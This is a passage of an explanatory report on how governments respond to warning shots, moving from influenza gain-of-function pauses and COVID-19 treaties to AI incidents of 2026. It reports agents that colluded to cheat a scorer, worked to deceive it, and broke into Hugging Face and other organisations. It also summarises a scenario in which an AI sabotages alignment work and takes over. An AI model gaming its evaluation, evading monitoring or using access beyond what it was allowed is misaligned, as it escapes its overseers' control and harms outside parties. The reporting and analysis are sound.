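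The episode is an encouraging precedent for AI in one respect, because scientists restrained themselves in response to an argument, though no disaster had occurred. This contradicts the idea that people act only after harm. But they paused only a few experiments, for seven months, and they themselves wrote the conditions for resuming.

### The influenza pauses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters said the experiments showed that the virus could start a pandemic and would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the wild virus. Opponents feared that the modified virus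 would escape, or that someone would use the published methods to make a weapon. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, then withdrew its objection in 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers promised to stop this work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and ended it in January 2013, saying that scientists in countries with suitable rules should resume. Like the 1974 pause, theirs was voluntary and narrow. It covered one virus. But Berg's committee had acted before most of the experiments took place, whereas the influenza researchers acted after the modified viruses existed and had become front-page news.

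The American rules that followed were equally narrow. The first framework covered only influenza, and a series of biosafety scares in 2014 led the government to look further (Evans and Muldoon, 2021). Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, might have been exposed to live anthrax, and another of the agency's laboratories sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers at NIH also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made it hard to argue that the best laboratories never made mistakes.

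That October the government stopped funding selected experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. SARS and MERS are caused by coronaviruses and have led to deadly outbreaks. Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, a term that also covers much work that isn't dangerous. Evans and Muldoon describe how scientists adapted the MERS virus to infect mice, which normally resist it, to study the human disease. NIH soon exempted some projects like this from the pause. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2021), the government lifted the pause in 2017 and required the health department to weigh risks and benefits before funding work that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The department referred only a handful of projects for this review in the following years. The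 *Bulletin* adds that the search for the origin of COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in the oversight both before and after 2017.

### COVID-19 and the treaties

COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. The range is wide because many countries kept poor records. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

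Governments responded with two international agreements. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set out how countries must prepare for and report outbreaks. In June 2024 governments amended them to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and to promise poorer countries more help with money and medical supplies. The amendments came into force in September 2025. The United States rejected them and left WHO in January 2026.

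The second agreement, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, was new. WHO's member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. Under it, countries should prevent outbreaks, share technology and supplies, and strengthen their health systems. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, and although it mentions laboratory safety, it forbids no experiments. It will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, and as of early December 2026, countries cannot yet sign it.

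The obstacle is an annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits. Countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return companies that use them would provide a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Countries need to finish the annex before they can sign the agreement, according to a WHO statement of May 2026 reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. They had hoped to adopt the annex that month but gave themselves up to another year. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, the July talks stalled over whether users could obtain genetic sequences anonymously, as developed countries wanted. If they could, nobody would know which companies owed vaccines to whom, and poorer countries would give up samples with no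 guarantee of a return. The Americans and Soviets had a similar quarrel in 1946 over who should give something up first.

Talks continued slowly in the autumn. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and that some saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. At the start of November, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, was joining the leadership of the negotiations. Two weeks later, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. That would be more than seven years after the pandemic began, compared with five months for the two conventions after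 Chernobyl. The annex would commit companies to give away valuable products, which is more than those conventions required.

Even if both agreements take full effect, they will guard against the spread of disease without limiting research that might start an outbreak. Governments also did not spend heavily on protection. A reader who replied to Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* wrote that American politicians dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill. The reader thought supporters had enough influence in the administration to get the money proposed but too little to protect it from competing interests.

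### American limits on risky research

The United States eventually restricted research in May 2024, when the White House issued stricter rules for reviewing federally funded work on dangerous pathogens. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the rules to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 was first detected. Scientists in those studies had altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The final rules covered fewer experiments than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists.

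On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for any experiment that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or carries a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. An independent board must review projects that might meet this definition. Institutions and scientists that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

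The policy bans federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Companies that take no federal money may continue the research, although the policy urges them to adopt similar oversight. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous research funded by other sources. Purely computational research, including the design of new organisms on a computer, is generally still allowed, and the White House will form a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. The policy also "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, but it can bind foreign scientists only if they want American grants.

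Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance on applying the policy, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency flagged in 2025 stay on hold until its own requirements are in place. The first effect of the executive order was therefore a third pause, this time without an agreed list of what it covered.

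Scientists disagree about the policy. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it will stop carefully regulated research and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Some people who had wanted stricter rules are unhappy too. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control of this research, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has opposed the research for years, is more pleased. He writes in *Caring, the problem within* that it took 13 years to get this far and that the decisive push came unexpectedly, from a presidential order. He adds that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed.

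### From COVID-19 to AI

Soares thinks that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they will not restrain AI, a harder case with far more money behind it. Yudkowsky is also pessimistic. He regards COVID-19 as a disaster caused by a synthetic pathogen and has complained that the main American reaction was to turn against vaccines.

Yudkowsky's description assumes an answer to where the virus came from, which is the question that causes the most trouble for the argument. Nobody has established whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and Axios' *The two-sided risks of lab-enhanced viruses* (2021) judged that the world may never know unless China becomes much more open. American intelligence agencies have since reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Someone who thinks the virus came from a market would not see a ban on laboratory enhancement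 as addressing the pandemic's cause. COVID-19 did not meet the attribution condition for a warning shot, so it provides little evidence about what governments would do after a disaster whose cause they accepted.

How strongly the weak response to COVID-19 counts as evidence that governments can't respond well to a clear warning depends on how likely capable governments were to fail too. To use invented figures, suppose someone in 2019 gave even odds that governments were capable, and that incapable governments had a 90% chance of responding as weakly as real ones did. If capable governments had a 30% chance of responding that weakly, the probability that governments are capable falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. But if the uncertain origin of the pandemic meant that even capable governments had a 70% chance of doing little about research, the probability falls only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9),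 or about 44%.

The vaccines are a second problem for the broad form of the argument, that governments are simply incompetent. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. The American government paid for manufacturing before it knew which vaccines would work. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year. This success is less comforting about AI, because officials were good at paying companies to build something quickly. After an AI disaster, the equivalent might be a crash programme to build defensive AI, which could speed up the development that Soares wants to stop.

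Several people who replied to Soares disputed the inference from the easier case to the harder one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even if the first is harder, and that COVID-19 is "just one example". Another commenter argued, as an example, that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments largely managed, was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because the incentives to get the weapons were much stronger. A third replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and had the power to coerce them. So the difficulty of restricting a technology depends on who wants it and who can stop them, and success in one field is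 a poor guide to success in another.

Rob Bensinger defended Soares by narrowing the claim. According to Bensinger, Soares thinks AI is a much harder problem than any that governments have solved, so a plan that relies on governments needs some sign that they can do better than they ever have. In this account, COVID-19 was probably the last good chance to see such a sign, and none appeared. Bensinger said Soares did not mean that one failure proves governments never do anything right. The narrower claim is easier to accept, but it depends heavily on the prior belief that AI is so difficult. Someone who thinks a modest delay or a few inspections would be enough does not need governments to do better than they have before.

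The American restrictions came after this exchange, and they count partly against Soares. He wrote in October 2022 that attempts to change policy had achieved approximately nothing, and thirty-one months later the American government suspended funding for the research he had named. A reader had asked him at the time whether restrictions within the next year would change his estimate of how useful a warning shot would be, and the American restrictions came too late to meet that standard. They also fell far short of the worldwide ban he had used as his test. And they depended heavily on one election, in which a president who blamed a laboratory for the pandemic took office and then appointed officials who agreed with him. Kingdon's model allows for this, since a change in politics can open a policy window years after the event that exposed the problem, but this is a slow and unreliable way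 to get a policy.

The economic part of Soares's argument does not depend on COVID-19, and the later restrictions do not weaken it. One commenter recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Gain-of-function research nearly fits that description, since it had few defenders outside virology and no large industry, yet limiting it in one country still took 13 years by Wain-Hobson's count. AI companies, by contrast, have customers, investors and governments that want their products. But elected officials may feel more pressure to act on AI, because many people use it and have opinions about it, while few people outside biology had heard of gain-of-function research before 2020.

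## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response to them

Until the summer of 2026, people who argued about how governments would respond to an AI disaster had to reason from past cases involving reactors, viruses and satellites. That July, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. An agent is an AI model that independently pursues a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. None of the incidents hurt anyone or did much damage. By early December, companies had paused some of their work and politicians had proposed several laws, but the United States still had no binding limit on how fast companies could develop AI.

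### The attack on Hugging Face

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* bases its account of the attack on OpenAI's report and conference talk and on an independent investigation. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that campaigns on AI risk, so its commentary is not neutral, but the outline of events is not in serious dispute.

In early July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. By mistake, about a third of the exercises were impossible, and training had taught the agents to keep trying. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. After four hours they had a way of cheating that would have worked on every exercise. But they came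 to believe that the automatic scorer would detect the cheating, so they spent the next five days in organised teams looking for ways to deceive it.

In this effort, the agents left OpenAI's systems and entered those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, where they expected to find information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of one. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped at the same moment, which nobody has explained. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

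Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters and set off an alarm. OpenAI took responsibility two days later. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study the safety of AI models, then had six days of supervised access to OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. They did not examine the break-in at OpenAI itself, so the only account of it is the company's.

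### Other incidents

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and 80,000 Hours both list incidents that came to light afterwards:

| Disclosed | Whose models | What happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models intruded on three organisations during tests | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs |
| 4 August | Models under test at the UK AI Security Institute | 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs | The institute reported it |
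| 5 August | Meta | A Muse model broke into another company during a test | Meta reported it |
| 4 September | OpenAI | Agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June | Independent researchers published evidence |
| 11 September | OpenAI | Agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI confirmed it |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test | The *Wall Street Journal* asked Google about it |
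| 28 September | Unconfirmed | Agents tried to break into a Canadian government website | The research laboratory Transluce reported it |

Transluce said the Canadian attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. *Trump rechazó una regulación global de la IA*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites.

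At least three of the incidents happened in May or June but became public in September, two of them after outsiders had started asking questions. Developers had less reason to search their old records before the Hugging Face attack. These dates therefore don't show that AI models suddenly began to misbehave in July. The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look, and it could fall again if they stop looking.

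### What people took the attack to mean

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and thought there might not be another as clear. In the cheating cases publicly known six months earlier, a single agent typically altered a test or found an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some accepted failure on their own exercises so the group could learn something useful. Cotra expected that within about six months agents would be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She also expected later groups to be harder to detect, because the July agents had been trying to fool an automatic scorer and had made little effort to hide from people.

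Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, draws a similar lesson in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He grants that the damage was minimal but argues that a more capable group with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

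Others see a failure of engineering and supervision. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists facts that support this view, though it rejects the view itself. The agents were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards for it, and the company may have set up the test environment badly. Anthropic and Meta also blamed misconfigured tests for their incidents. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, says that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only because of the attack. If poor supervision was the whole problem, safer testing and better monitoring would fix it, and AI development would not need to slow down.

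Poor engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked a company, and the next group might escape from a better test environment. Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute make it hard to blame one careless company, although we would expect such incidents if the whole industry tests its models carelessly.

A third view is that the agents were only following OpenAI's instruction to complete the exercises. Astral Codex Ten accepts this description but argues that it is not reassuring. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, and it is also following instructions. Writers on AI safety call a system misaligned if it pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend, so the disagreement is partly about what "misaligned" means. It is also about facts. The August investigation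 found that the agents already had a way to get the answers when they went to Hugging Face, and that they wanted to avoid being caught. Early commentators, including Astral Codex Ten, had thought they went there for the answers. An agent that sacrifices its own score for the group is also doing more than completing its exercise. But training that rewards success above everything else might produce all of this behaviour in agents with no desire for power.

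A few people suspected a publicity stunt, since a story about a brilliant AI hacker might impress customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* replies that OpenAI would hardly invent an incident that made it stop training, but this relies on OpenAI's word that it stopped for that reason. Better evidence against a stunt is that Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI said anything, and that outside investigators saw the agents' records. The attack was real, but the companies involved had an interest in how people described it. Hugging Face benefits when people use freely downloadable models, and its chief executive promoted the idea that one of these, from China, had heroically defended the company. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had only helped to analyse the records after the attack was over.

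Astral Codex Ten also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the small amount of damage reassuring. It compares the damage to the first light rain of a hurricane, which shows that the storm has arrived but not how strong it will get. This is a fair reply if later agents will be much more capable. Anyone who expects progress to level off can reasonably give the light damage more weight, and the attack does not show which expectation is right.

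### Company pauses

On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, thinks its main purpose was to create common knowledge. Each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its competitors would continue. If they all learn that the others would stop too, an agreement becomes much easier, at least among American companies.

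OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said around the same time that the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training. On 26 August OpenAI reported that it had locked away the weights of the model involved and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run two days later. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a non-binding call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks.

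OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that the pause covered the training and evaluation of most of OpenAI's capable models, and that OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors as a result. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

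Anthropic's response began with Amodei's essay of 12 September, which proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman said he agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI.

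### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continued. According to Amodei, six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

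He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on making its successors more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every *g* days and then stops all capability research for *w* days. The rate at which new models appear falls by

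w / (g + w).

For example, if *g* is 120, a 14-day wait slows progress by about 10% and a 75-day wait slows it by about 38%. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the waiting period as one of five principles for federal legislation. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to independent testing, and admit outside evaluators. A regulator could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

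A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. A company would have to show that it could control the risks of one level before moving to the next. As a rough measure of intelligence they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n),

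where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would score 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. UA.News adds that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

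Critics attacked the proposals on different grounds. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts, so nobody can check that a delay took place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that a company winning the race should not decide the race's speed. Others find the plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that "Laws are better" than blog posts (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's best practices still "woefully inadequate" and so sees little benefit in other companies copying them.

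### Congress, the White House and the states

Members of Congress had proposals ready within days of OpenAI's admission. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems quickly, including when they lose control of one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a new version of a bill that would require developers to explain publicly why they believe their systems are safe, report critical incidents and undergo audits. Astral Codex Ten welcomed both bills but said it was too soon to credit the attack for them. Obernolte and Trahan had already been revising theirs for some time.

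Other moves in Congress responded directly to the attack. Thirty House Democrats led by Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August, and on 2 September he called its answers insufficient. The next day he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He said it was "reckless" for the company to continue testing after discovering that the test environment was compromised.

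President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

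The binding American rules come from the states and predate the attack. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though the New York law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Neither law limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may improve it. Companies have often lobbied for federal rules that would override such laws. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the part on state laws. Amodei now says federal rules should set a minimum that states may exceed.

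### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Like the early-notification convention adopted after Chernobyl, the channel does not require either country to give anything up. Even so, the two leaders had not settled the details when they met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen.

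That morning Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he then said the United States would oppose global regulation and anything else that might "control and stifle" the technology. Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more closely on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

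The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug at Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year. But the two leaders disagreed over American restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips, and a consultant told the newspaper that progress would be much easier on agricultural trade than on AI or chips. They were discussing how to tell each other about accidents, but unlike the Americans and Soviets in 1946, they were not considering a detailed plan for controlling the technology.

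### The network outages of mid-November

While Trump was travelling in Asia, a run of computer failures gave Americans another reason to worry about AI. On 11 or 12 November (reports differ), Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had failures on 16 November, as did Apple, the hotel company Marriott and a classified National Security Agency network on 17 November.

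The available findings point to separate technical faults. International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect introduced in July, which caused problems to spread from server to server once traffic increased. The FAA found that excessive data traffic had destabilised its old equipment while a contractor was installing a new router. Both said they had no evidence that AI was responsible, although Microsoft's report was preliminary and the FAA was still looking for the root cause. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) attributes most of the other outages to faulty updates, a software bug and routine maintenance. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate event.

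In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the head of Guardrail Technologies says that so many failures in such a short time are too improbable to be a coincidence. How improbable they are depends on how often such failures normally happen. If failures at prominent organisations are independent and average one a week, a week with six or more should occur about once in 32 years. If they average two a week, it should occur about once in 14 months. Journalists also report minor outages more readily after a major one, which makes clusters look larger than they are.

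Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI had contributed indirectly. He argued that AI tools now find weaknesses in huge numbers of systems at once, so companies and agencies rush to install repairs, and the hurried repairs cause failures. Clayton also blamed widespread repairs and upgrades, but denied that there had been a cyberattack. Warner's explanation is plausible in general, but no one has shown that it applies to the Microsoft defect or the FAA's router. Even if it is correct, it would more likely lead to spending on better computer systems than to limits on AI.

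### How far the response got

The main measures differ in their legal force and in whether they slow AI development at all:

| Measure | Date | Status | Slows development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California and New York | Before July 2026 | Binding, New York's from January 2027 | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | Proposed | No |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | July | Proposed | Not directly |
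| OpenAI's first pause | July–August | Voluntary | Yes, for weeks |
| Companies' cyber-defence pledge | 27 August | Voluntary | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 3 September | Proposed | Yes |
| OpenAI's second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Voluntary | Yes |
| US–China incident channel | September | Agreed, details unsettled in November | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | No |
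| Anthropic's training delay | November–January | Voluntary | Yes, by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 30 November | Voluntary | Slightly |
| Amodei's five principles | 30 November | Proposed | Yes |
| OpenAI's limits on intelligence | 30 November | Proposed | Yes, if anyone can define them |

Nothing in the table is a binding limit on development, even though Congress, the press and the leaders of two great powers paid attention to the attack and people did not doubt that AI was responsible. Attribution, which MIRI considers a weak point of many possible warning shots, was unusually easy because OpenAI had the records and admitted responsibility. Without such records for the November outages, officials denied that AI was involved, experts asked for investigations, and a senator suggested that AI played a role that is very hard to prove or disprove.

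Public figures disagreed about what to do. Sanders and Casar wanted a ban, Amodei wanted slower progress, and Trump wanted neither. In a YouGov poll that 80,000 Hours dates to 14 September, half of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. This doesn't show which policy they favored, because someone with that concern can still want the United States to stay ahead of China. A single poll taken after the attack also can't show how much the attack changed people's minds.

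The lack of a ready policy also mattered. The bills that legislators had nearly finished in July dealt with shutdown switches, reports and audits. People who wanted to slow development were still asking for the means to do it. In their letter, the employees requested work on tools that did not yet exist, the Sanders–Casar bill would leave the safety rules to a future regulator, and Amodei described his November principles as an early outline. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was suddenly obvious and the politics were partly favourable, but the nearly finished bills were for something milder than a slowdown.

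The voluntary measures were the first to slow development, but a company can drop them at any time. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was still willing to slow down nine months later, when it announced the delay, but its February decision shows that it may not always be.

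### What the incidents caused

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest effects of the incidents. Altman linked the first to the Hugging Face attack, and the September pause followed a security failure at the company. The congressional letters and investigations also concerned the attack, and Sanders and Casar cited it when they announced their bill. Without the attack, these events would probably not have happened when they did.

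The attack did not give the companies the idea for their broader proposals, which they had made before it happened. Business Standard reports that in June, a month before the attack, Amodei called for mandatory testing, outside assessment and government power to restrict dangerous systems in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Altman and Pachocki had also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). The attack may have made the companies more willing to act on these ideas, since Amodei names it as one of two things that convinced him to call for slower progress in September. The other was AI's growing ability to build its own successors, which might have convinced him on its own.

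The cause of Anthropic's November delay is even harder to identify. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". This seems to rule out a new failure at Anthropic as the trigger. The July attack could still have raised his standards, which would be the kind of indirect effect that Cotra and other alarmed observers hoped for.

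Money is another possible influence. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised about $81 billion. Tech Trenches found that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its prospectus of 26 October. The delay was probably genuine, because a false statement there could have had legal consequences, but Anthropic announced it as a safety measure only after the sale. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed a slower pace.

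Political events overlapped in the same way. The American midterm elections took place in November, and Trump's party lost seats, so members of Congress had reasons to talk about AI that autumn whether or not they expected to pass a law. The talks with China were also already planned. Hashim mentioned in July that the two governments were expected to begin a dialogue on AI in September. The attack may have led them to create a channel specifically for incidents, but they would probably have discussed AI safety anyway.

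## Plans and scenarios for an international halt

In an international halt, the main countries developing AI would jointly enforce a stop to the development of more capable systems. By December 2026 no two governments had agreed to stop any AI development, though AI companies had slowed their own work for weeks at a time, and Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed slower or capped progress that November. People have explored the idea of a halt through scenarios, draft treaties, chip designs and game theory. They usually explain how inspectors would catch cheating in much more detail than what would lead governments to agree.

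### One leak and two endings

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published in April 2025. In it, a model called Agent-4 does most of the AI research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, by September 2027. This includes alignment research, which tries to make a system's goals match the ones its makers intended. Safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The researchers write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

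The public response is about as strong as anyone hoping for a warning shot could want. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

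In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick changes that remove the warning signs without fixing the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and by 2029 the United States and China have built frightening new arsenals with their AIs' help. The two governments then make peace, and each replaces its AI with a jointly designed one under international monitoring. But the old AIs proposed this deal and designed the new system to serve themselves, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone. Both governments keep the agreement, but it fails because inspectors can confirm which model is running on a chip without knowing what that model will do.

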